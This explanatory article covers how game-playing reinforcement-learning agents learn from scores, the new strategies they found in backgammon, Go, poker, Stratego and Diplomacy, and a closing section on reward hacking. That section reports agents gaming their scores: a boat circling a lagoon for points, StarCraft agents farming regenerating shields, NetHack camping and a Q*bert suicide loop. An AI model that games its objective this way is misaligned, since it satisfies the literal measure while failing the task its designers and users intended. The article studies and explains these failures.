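# Game-playing agents that find new strategies to raise their score, and what this shows about optimising a number

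## How a game-playing agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Games have long been its best-known testing ground because they provide a small world to act in and a score to raise. Agents trained on game scores have repeatedly found tactics that nobody taught them. Some of these tactics beat the best human players, while others earned many points without completing the task the designers intended. The same procedure produces both kinds of tactic, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

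In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls being taught as a student that computers could never do anything new because they are deterministic, and later working on game programs whose moves seemed new. Classic chess programs searched through possible continuations and used a formula to score each position. Alan Turing described this design in 1952, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined such networks with a search method, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, when experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away.

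### The loop

An agent plays a game in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or the position of the pieces, and picks an action. The game then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number that may be zero or negative. The agent picks actions using its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in every situation. A run, also called an "episode", lasts from the start of a game to its end.

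An agent that looked only at the next reward would play badly, because good moves often pay late. Training therefore aims at the return, the total reward from some moment onward, and most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive on the third step count for 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Discounting therefore discourages an agent from putting off its scoring. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that agents generally train better on the discounted total, even though Atari researchers judge them by the undiscounted one.

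The return lies in the future, so the agent has to forecast it. The estimated value of an action is a forecast of the return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that in Seaquest, a submarine game, this estimate peaks when a torpedo is about to hit an enemy.

### How an accident becomes a habit

An example game has three situations. In the Courtyard, the agent can pick up a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the run, or walk through a gate into the Corridor for no points. In the Corridor, it can sit down, which earns nothing and ends the run, or open a door to the Treasury, again for no points. In the Treasury, it can leave with nothing or open a chest worth 10 points, and either choice ends the run.

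The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent predicted and what it now has reason to expect. The step size α sets the fraction of that error that each update corrects. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. When a run ends, there is no next situation, so the term for the next situation is zero.

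Suppose the agent finds the coin first. Each time it takes the coin, its estimate for the coin moves closer to 1, rising to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Later, by chance, it goes through the gate, opens the door and opens the chest. The estimates for the gate and the door stay at 0, because those steps gave no reward and led to situations in which every estimate was still 0. The estimate for the chest rises from 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent happens to take the same route again, opening the door now leads to a situation with a best estimate of 5, so the estimate for the door rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. On the third pass, the estimate for the gate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 2.25) ≈ 1.01.

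| Passes along the full route | Gate | Door | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| in the long run | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The agent's behaviour changes after the third pass, because 1.01 is more than the coin's estimate can ever be. Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten, acts at random the tenth time, and breaks ties by chance. The probability of reaching the chest on any run is then about 1 in 80 before the first trip, 1 in 42 before the second, 1 in 22 before the third, and 6 in 7 after that. The change also depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.3, the chest would be worth only 0.9 from the Courtyard, and the coin would be the better choice.

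A table of estimates works for three rooms but not for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions, of which a program will only ever visit a tiny fraction. A neural network replaces the table. It computes an estimate from the observation, and the correction changes the network's weights, so learning from one position also changes the estimates for similar positions. The first deep Atari agents received only raw screenshots, so they even had to learn what counts as an object.

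Other methods adjust the policy directly. The most common is Proximal Policy Optimisation, or PPO. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two parts that work together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return to expect from each situation. Training makes an action more probable in a situation if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one round, because a large change based on a small sample of play often makes the policy worse.

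### Exploration and credit

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would have kept picking up the coin for ever. The agent reached the chest only because it sometimes took an action with a lower estimate, which researchers call exploration. Exploration can lower the score because most random actions are poor, and there is no general rule for how much an agent should explore. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, so the policy takes longer to settle.

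In some games, a beginner loses points by exploring. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports tests of early learning agents on 55 Atari games. In Tennis, none of them did better than a program that did nothing. Winning a point takes a fairly elaborate sequence of actions, while a player who in effect refuses to play loses no points, so almost all of a beginner's evidence is against playing.

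The second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions earned a reward. In the three-room game, credit moved back one room per pass, and the whole route was three actions long. Over longer stretches, the discount shrinks distant rewards too much. With γ at 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value, while at 0.99 it keeps over a third. Agents in long games therefore need a factor close to 1, but then a great many actions could have earned each point.

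The two difficulties occur together in games where each tool is needed to make the next. In Minecraft, a player needs wood for a crafting table, then the table and more wood for a pickaxe, and so on until they can mine a diamond deep underground. According to Scientific American, earlier programs relied on videos of human play or on researchers leading them through the steps, whereas the agent Dreamer reached the diamond through its own trial and error. Designers can also reward the agent for intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping, but this causes other problems.

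### Self-play and evolutionary search

In a two-player game, a fixed opponent soon stops being useful for training. An agent that faces a weak opponent learns only how to beat weak play, while a beginner that faces a strong one loses every game and can't tell which moves were better. Self-play solves this by having the agent play current or earlier versions of itself, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a batch of games, the algorithm updates the policy, the improved policy is also used as the opponent, and the process repeats. Winning tactics become more frequent, which increases the pressure to find a counter to them. Keeping some earlier versions among the opponents helps prevent the agent from losing old skills that its latest opponent no longer tests.

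David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, regards self-play as creative in itself. In his account, self-play keeps trying variations, adopts whatever currently works, and accumulates millions of "micro discoveries". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this account in its collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems. AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned Go without human games, trained this way for 40 days.

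Evolutionary search is a cruder way to raise a score, and it produced several famous cases of unexpected behaviour. The program starts with a population of policies, plays each one through whole games, keeps those with the highest totals, makes copies with small random changes, and repeats the process. It doesn't estimate values or assign credit to individual actions.

In the three-room example, a policy is a list of three two-way choices, so there are eight policies. Four take the coin and score 1. One goes through the gate and on to the chest for 10, and the other three go through the gate and score nothing. Selection depends only on these totals, so it does not distinguish between the four policies that take the coin, although they would act differently in the rooms they never enter. One of them has "door" and "chest" as its unused choices, and a single random change, from coin to gate,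 raises its score from 1 to 10. The same change in any of the other three lowers the score to 0, and selection removes that copy. Evolutionary search can therefore preserve choices that have not yet affected the score, and later make what looks like a sudden jump. It is also wasteful, because it ignores everything that happened during a run except the total.

### Why games, and why the score

Games are easy to repeat and measure. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, calls them "microcosms", closed worlds that contain some of the difficulties an agent would meet outside. Bellemare and colleagues chose the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, for three more specific reasons. It had more than 500 original games, varied enough that doing well across many of them would suggest some general ability. People with no stake in the research had designed the games, so researchers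 could not tailor the test to a favourite algorithm, even unwittingly. A modern computer could also run them at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed.

The games already keep score, so nobody has to define good play for each of several dozen games or judge millions of runs. The software that Bellemare and colleagues released reads each game's running score and detects when the game ends. It typically gives the agent the change in score from one frame to the next as its reward. Laboratories can also use the scores to compare their results, with a human player's score as a rough yardstick.

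Researchers knew early that this convenience had a drawback. Machado and colleagues call the score a natural measure but warn that in some games an agent can maximise it by going round a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. They kept the score because nearly everyone used it. Many Atari agents train on a simplified version of the score, with every reward reduced to −1, 0 or 1 so that one set of learning parameters works across games. An event worth 1,000 points then counts the same as one worth 10.

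### Twenty billion steps

A recent result in Craftax, a dungeon game that researchers built for testing agents, best shows how much trial and error this takes. The game has 67 achievements, from placing a plant to beating the final boss on level 8, and the agent receives a reward the first time it unlocks each one in a run. A run can last 100,000 steps. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no algorithm trained on Craftax was known to have got past the first four levels. In September, Cornelisse reported a policy that makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to level 6. It earns a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. The network started from random weights and trained with PPO for 20 billion steps. At one action per second, a person would need more than 600 years without sleep to play that much.

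Cornelisse also measured what an agent can achieve by chance. An untrained network, whose choices are close to random, played 1,000 runs of up to 10,000 steps each. It had little trouble waking up, placing plants and making wooden pickaxes, but it placed a stone in only about 1 run in 100 and entered the dungeon in about 4 in 1,000. Some 53 of the 67 achievements never occurred. An agent can therefore learn these only in stages. Early rewards change its policy, the changed policy takes it to places that random play did not reach, and there it can earn new achievements by chance.

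More training steps do not guarantee progress through the whole chain. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that in a simpler version of the game, an agent trained for 10 billion steps collected a diamond, one of the last items in that version's chain, in only 35% of 10,000 runs. Beukman and colleagues saw standard PPO stall before 10 billion steps in Kinetix, a world of simulated physics puzzles. They traced such stalls to updates that were too large for the amount of play they were based on, so the policy kept moving around near a good solution without settling on it. When they ran more than a million copies of the game in parallel, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps.

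The agent is never told in any of these runs what the reward is meant to measure. Craftax's designers reward achievements because achievements mark progress through the game, but the policy receives only the reward. Dharna and colleagues attribute many surprises to this gap between a designer's implicit goal and the agent's explicit objective. In their example, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cupboards. A boat-racing agent that circles for points and never finishes the course shows the same gap in a game. The update rule for the three rooms uses the reward, the discount and the estimates, but not the purpose of the reward. If the ten points in the Treasury came from a programming error, and the designer had wanted the agent to bring back the coin, every figure in the table would be the same.

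## New strategies that win the game as its players understand it

In backgammon, Go or poker, the score measures what the designers want the agent to do, which is to win under the rules. An agent that wins in a way nobody expected has still done what they wanted. These games are therefore good places to look for discoveries, as long as we can say what counts as new.

The philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that has it, even if others have had it before, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A game-playing agent's strategy can be new to its designers without being historically new, because designers often know less about a game than its best players do. When an Atari agent surprised its developers by tunnelling through the side of the wall in Breakout, many people who played the game already knew the trick.

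An agent that starts from random play constantly meets the psychological standard, because everything it learns is new to it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which began with only the rules of chess. Its developers looked up every opening that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had discovered each one during self-play and played it frequently. These openings were already known, but AlphaZero found them without learning from human play, which is good evidence that they are strong and not just customary.

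Whether a strategy is historically new can depend on little more than when the experiment was run. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Agents trained with a method called M-FOS learned "extortion", a strategy that links the two players' payoffs so that the opponent does best by accepting the smaller share of the gains. Theorists had described extortion at most a decade earlier. If the experiment had come first, the same training run would have produced a historically new strategy. Judging historical novelty therefore requires checking the human record in each case.

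### Opening moves in backgammon

Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around the board's 24 points, and a player can hit an opponent's checker that is alone on a point, sending it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself.

TD-Gammon's best-known departure from expert practice was in how it played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. For about 30 years, experts had used the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. Fifteen of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit that checker. If the opponent misses, the player can usually cover it and hold one of the most valuable blocking points on the board. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to "split" its two rearmost checkers, which risks very little. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion,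 published an analysis by the program that favoured the split. A few top players tried it and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from competition.

In a more complicated case, from the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's play matched half of his, but used the rest of the roll to move two back checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would have rejected this move because they thought the 21 point was the better defensive position. The program's analysis rated its own play nearly a tenth of a point per game better than Sylvester's, and Tesauro reports that many experts then revised their view of the 17 point.

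Both analyses used a "rollout", in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with fresh dice and compares the average results. This is much more reliable than opinion, but because the program chooses the moves, the rollout can repeat its mistakes.

This happened with the slot. Robertie (2006) recalls in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* that slotting leads more often to "back games", in which a player who is far behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late hit. Early programs played back games very badly, so they undervalued slotting. As later programs improved, the slot became the best play again with 2-1, while splitting remained clearly right with 4-1 and slightly better with 5-1. The best play depends on where the rest of the roll puts the other checker. With 4-1 it lands on the 9 point, from which 30 of the 36 possible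 next rolls make a good new blocking point, so the player doesn't need to risk slotting. With 2-1 it lands on the 11 point, where it does little.

Robertie also points out that the split was not new. It had been the accepted play with 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s, when an influx of chess players brought in a more ambitious style. TD-Gammon found it independently, and its real contribution was that it led experts to test a habit they had stopped questioning. Their eventual rule is more precise than either the old consensus or the program's first correction.

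### Move 37 and the corner sequences

Go programs had been weak for decades. According to a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, the strongest program in 2000 lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves. Programmers did not know how to code a Go player's judgement of who is ahead on a half-finished board.

AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves were plausible, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. During a match it searched ahead through the more promising moves. In the second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn early to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which is usually thought to give the opponent too much secure territory along the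 edge. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. The opponent's territory was worth less than the stone's influence over the centre.

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, put the probability that a human would play there at about 1 in 10,000. The estimate came from the part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves. It measures how unusual the move was, not how good, since most moves that experts would almost never play are bad. Unlike a program that only imitates people, AlphaGo also searched ahead and estimated who was winning, and it played the move because these outweighed the prediction.

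The move's contribution to the win is harder to establish, because AlphaGo won the match so clearly that it might well have won this game with an ordinary move. Players' later response to the move is better evidence of its value. In the account that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver says that people now regard such a move as reasonable and it has become part of Go knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered known Go strategies before it found new ones. Go players study *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that generations of players have refined. According to Plaat, the program at first favoured a weak corner move, and ten training hours later it preferred a better sequence. It moved from beginners' joseki to advanced ones, a progression that Go players recognised from their own studies. After 36 hours it overtook the original AlphaGo. Later it began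 to drop some human joseki in favour of variations that people did not know. Silver says that top players have since studied these variations and adopted them as new norms.

The program's early joseki were new only to the program, which Boden calls psychological creativity, while some of its later ones were new to everyone, which she calls historical creativity. The training procedure was the same throughout, and nothing in it marked when the program went beyond human knowledge.

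### How self-play builds a strategy

In its first few thousand training games, TD-Gammon learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving checkers alone, and build new points. Tesauro noticed that each of these lessons gives a feature of the board a fixed value, regardless of the rest of the position. Several tens of thousands of games later, the network had learned values that depend on context. For example, the 7 point is useful for blocking early in the game but becomes a liability once the player's other checkers have gone past it. The simple lessons already made the program better than a typical human beginner. Because it played both sides, they also gave it sensible games from which to learn the exceptions.

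Each improvement also changes the value of the agent's other moves, because its opponent has improved too. Suppose one corner sequence wins 55% of games against the replies the agent knows, and an alternative wins 51%. The agent will mostly play the first. If self-play then finds a better reply that cuts the first sequence's win rate to 48%, the alternative becomes the better choice, even though its win rate is still 51%. AlphaGo Zero probably discarded joseki in this way. Enough of Silver's "micro discoveries" can add up to a strategy that looks like a sudden advance to an outsider.

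In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, a policy that in a balanced game does not lose on average against any opponent. Such a policy does not depend on how people play, so an agent can learn it without ever playing against a person.

In large games, results fall short of the theorem because an agent sees only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Tesauro warned that self-play could settle on a terrible strategy that gives consistent results only because the program never reaches the positions that would expose its flaws. Earlier researchers had seen this in checkers and Go. Tesauro thought backgammon avoided the problem largely because the dice kept pushing the network into unfamiliar positions. In games without dice, designers have to add randomness.

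### Large bets and hidden pieces

Hidden information changes which strategies are good, because a player who always acts the same way with the same cards reveals those cards. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It surprised them with "overbets", which are bets far larger than the pot. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Noam Brown, one of Libratus's developers, explains that with $100 in the pot a human might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. The program would sometimes bet around $10,000. Good players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason.

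A simplified case shows why the bets can work. Suppose that one player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and that the opponent holds something in between. The pot is P and the bet is B. By calling, the opponent risks B to win P + B. Calling breaks even when the share of bluffs among the bets is

B / (P + 2B)

With a pot of $100 and a bet of $100, bluffs can make up one third of the hands a player bets, so a player who bets ten unbeatable hands can also bet five worthless ones. With a bet of $10,000, the share is almost one half, and the player can bet nearly ten worthless hands alongside the same ten unbeatable ones. In both cases the opponent gains nothing on average by calling or by folding, and the player who bets wins the equivalent of the whole pot on average. A larger bet lets the player earn that average while betting more worthless hands.

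The proportion of bluffs matters as much as the size of the bet. If a player bluffs too often, the opponent can profit by always calling, and if the player bluffs too rarely, the opponent can profit by always folding. Weak players who overbet get this proportion wrong, so experts had wrongly concluded from experience that overbetting itself was a mistake. At the end of each day, Libratus's developers gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held, and the program still won. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

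Stratego poses the same problem on a larger scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the board and wins by capturing the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's earlier agent DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that trained on 163 million games of self-play in one week. Training cost less than $8,000, including the network that guesses hidden pieces.

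Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the game calls the best Stratego player ever. Over three weeks, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. He also earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

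Players who watched the agent noticed that it did several things experts avoid, such as putting valuable pieces near the front. It also put its flag in a back corner more often than people do, though they consider that spot hard to defend. It tried some bluffs that people think are far too risky, and used other bluffs less often than they do. Its moves also revealed less about which piece was which. Much of this fits the poker calculation, since an opponent who cannot infer the pieces from their moves has to guess. Sokota and colleagues designed the training to keep the policy varied. When they reduced this pressure too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then became predictable, learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

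These descriptions of style come from players' impressions, and no experiment has measured the separate effects of the corner flags, the bluffs and the program's accurate play late in the game. The result of the match is much more certain than the explanation of which new habits produced it.

### A naval Germany

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, give their orders simultaneously, and can rarely win without cooperating. In the version without messages, they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

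The guarantee for self-play fails in seven-player Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that there may be many workable conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few, and that an agent playing copies of itself can settle on one that no human understands. DORA, an agent that learned without human games, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but against six humans it scored 13% on average, slightly below an equal share of 14.3%.

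Their own agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play tied to human play. It maximised

expected reward − λ × divergence from human play

where the divergence measures how far the agent's choices depart from those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets the price of departing. The team used a range of values for λ to represent different kinds of player, and let the agent itself play with a low one. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, with a standard error of 4 points each. They had the highest averages among players with more than two games, although the margins are too wide to show that they were better than the best humans.

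Germany traditionally relies on armies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related agent, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus instead played Germany mainly with fleets in the early game. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan concentrates on taking Scandinavia and collapses if France attacks from the west. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. In another game, the agent played England, gave up its entire homeland, took territory elsewhere, and later returned to finish in a very strong position.

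Unlike the strategies in Go and backgammon, this opening depends on what neighbouring players believe. If French players learned to attack a naval Germany, it would presumably lose much of its value. There is also less evidence for it. Zijlstra calls it extremely effective, but Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament scores cover whole games with all seven powers and do not isolate the opening. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked experts to judge anonymised games. One called the bolder version of Diplodocus "Exceptional" and another called it "Very weak". Each had seen a different set of seven games, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a risky style can look brilliant or foolish in so small a sample.

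### Why average return favours risks that experts avoid

Training raises the average return, regardless of how widely the results vary. If a bold line of play wins 60% of games and a solid one wins 55%, an agent that maximises wins will learn the bold line, even if its losses are quick and embarrassing. Dharna and colleagues cite research showing that people facing risk often use rules of thumb that give extra weight to the worst outcome, and suggest that this is why human experts keep a safety margin. Zijlstra, for example, thinks that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average with Diplodocus's opening, but he still doesn't play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

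A scoring rule can also push an agent towards risk. When a game of Diplomacy ends in a draw, a common rule scores each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing the result by the sum of everyone's squares. Suppose five players survive. A cautious player who finishes with 6 centres, against 7 for each of the others, scores 36/232, or 15.5%. A gambler finishes half the time with 10 centres, against 6 for each of the others, and scores 41.0%. The other half of the time, the gambler finishes with 2, against 8 for each of the others, and scores 1.5%. Both players average 6 centres, but the gambler's average score is 21.3%, over a third higher. Such a rule rewards risk directly, so the agent's boldness partly reflects the rule.

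The same indifference to variation can lead to cautious play. In backgammon, TD-Gammon chose a safer opening than the one experts favoured. In its eleventh game against Niemeijer, Ataraxos accepted an early draw where a human would more likely have pressed ahead, because it rated trying to make progress as likely to lose. These agents do not share experts' habits about which risks are acceptable, and many of those habits turned out to be wrong, some too cautious and others too risky.

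### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Most of the evidence that agents changed human play comes from the recollections of players and developers. Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the change in Go in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each human move, KataGo chose the move it rated best and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The quality of the human move was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 97.

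The researchers measured a game's novelty by how early it reached its first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection. This move should come later as the collection grows, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it suddenly began to come earlier. The quality of moves also rose sharply from 2016–2017, after changing comparatively little in the previous 66 years.

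A regression linked the two trends, accounting for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table shows its results in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves before 2016.

| | The move that first left the record | All other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | −0.61 | 0 |
| After | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Change | +1.11 | +0.60 |

A professional who played a novel move used to lose about 0.6 points by it and now loses about 0.1. Novel moves improved almost twice as much as other moves but did not become better than them. The gain per move is small, but each player makes thirty of the sixty moves that the researchers rated.

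Shin and colleagues tested in five ways whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Play also improved later in the game, up to move 50, where memorising is hardly feasible because 99% of games no longer match any earlier game on record by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, and so from any memorised sequence, had improved as well. The other two tests concerned novelty. New moves came earlier in the game than before, even among those that differed from KataGo's choice. The trend hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new.

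These tests rule out memorising as the whole explanation, which is all that Shin and colleagues claim. The tests could still miss some copying. A player might borrow a move from another program, or play KataGo's second choice, and the analysis would treat it as the player's own. KataGo, which was used to rate the moves, is also similar to the programs that professionals now train with, so a shift towards their style would tend to score well. Backgammon players had the same problem with rollouts. KataGo also evaluates some positions wrongly, and opponents later learned to exploit this.

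The measure of novelty is also narrow. It counts only the first move in each game that departs from earlier recorded games, usually one of the first ten, and cannot distinguish a profound idea from an unusual order of moves. AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37, would almost certainly not have counted, because nearly every game has become new by then. Shin and colleagues did not establish that novelty caused the improvement. If professionals had learned better judgement from the programs, they would have left the known sequences earlier and lost less by doing so, and the figures would look much the same.

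## High scores without doing the intended task

Unlike Go and backgammon, most video games give points for things other than winning, and an agent trained on those points may score highly without finishing the game. Researchers call this an exploit, specification gaming or reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then.

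An exploit has to earn a high reward. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes agents for the submarine game Seaquest that dived to the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and soon died for lack of oxygen. These agents scored more than random play, but they had learned to play badly and had found no loophole. An agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward is also a different case, because it does the intended task throughout training and goes wrong only when its situation changes.

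Dharna and colleagues trace exploits to two sources, scoring flaws and environment flaws. With a scoring flaw, the agent plays the game as its makers built it, but the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. With an environment flaw, the scoring rule may be sensible, but the game allows something its makers didn't intend, such as pushing an object through a wall. Designers generally fix a scoring flaw by changing the reward and an environment flaw by changing the game. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the game together define the task.

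### Points for the wrong thing

Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

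A made-up course shows how such a loop can score more than finishing the race. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth one point each, ten steps apart, and the race ends at the last one. A boat circling in a lagoon near the start earns 3 points per 40-step lap for as long as it stays there. Racing earns points faster, at 4 every 40 steps, but stops at 20. The circling boat passes that total on its seventh lap and keeps scoring.

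The agent's choice then depends on how far ahead it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the race is worth about 8.3 from the start and endless circling about 6.1, so the agent races. With a factor of 0.999, which suits long games, the race is worth about 18 and circling about 74, so the agent circles.

Clark and Amodei suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race. They also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent that only copied people would not have circled the lagoon, but it would also have missed useful new strategies such as AlphaGo's move 37.

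Reward shaping can create the same kind of loop. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. After every step, the agents share a reward for the enemy health and shield points they have removed. The designers scaled this reward so that a battle should yield at most 20. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the test, the total can exceed 20 because health and shields grow back.

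Suppose the only enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and there are no bonuses. Destroying it earns a reward of 20. Removing its shield earns a third of that, and the agents can earn that third again if they wait for the shield to regenerate. Removing the shield three times earns as much as destroying the enemy, and the agents can still destroy it afterwards. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that trained agents did this against the Protoss, a race in the game whose shields regenerate, and passed up chances to eliminate enemy units.

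Designers accept such proxies because agents often reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back to the surface, which players call ascension. Beginners never get close to ascending. Agents therefore usually train on the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and reaches deeper levels. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for such agents, already questioned whether this score was enough to train an agent to solve the game.

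A competition the following year gave them reason for doubt. Many high-scoring agents "camped" on early levels, killing monsters over and over without going deeper. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) attributes this to the teams, many of which chose strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress into the dungeon. The best median score was still several orders of magnitude below that of a typical human ascension. Bots with hand-written rules had three times the median score of those that used deep reinforcement learning. Some of the camping may therefore have been a deliberate choice by people who knew the aim of the game and wanted to win the competition.

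In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the NetHack score alone. It hurried down the dungeon to collect points for new levels and the gold there before it was strong enough to survive. This was poor play rather than an exploit, because a second agent scored higher without training on the score. The second agent was rewarded according to a language model's preferences between events in the game, and it stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience.

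Researchers still use the NetHack score for training but no longer judge the result by score alone. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the change in score as the reward and reports a separate measure of progress, because a higher score does not always bring an agent closer to winning. Several theorems address when this kind of proxy fails. Exploration bonuses are also proxies, and one agent rewarded for unfamiliar screens in Pokémon stood watching animated flowers.

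The size of each reward also affects which exploits an agent learns. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on full Atari scores instead of reducing every reward to −1, 0 or 1, and found that the agents concentrated on events worth many points, sometimes neglecting the main objective. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, although it could not detect when the invincibility ran out.

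In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies. One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed it to its death. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. The game was working normally, and under its scoring rule this cycle earned more points than finishing the level.

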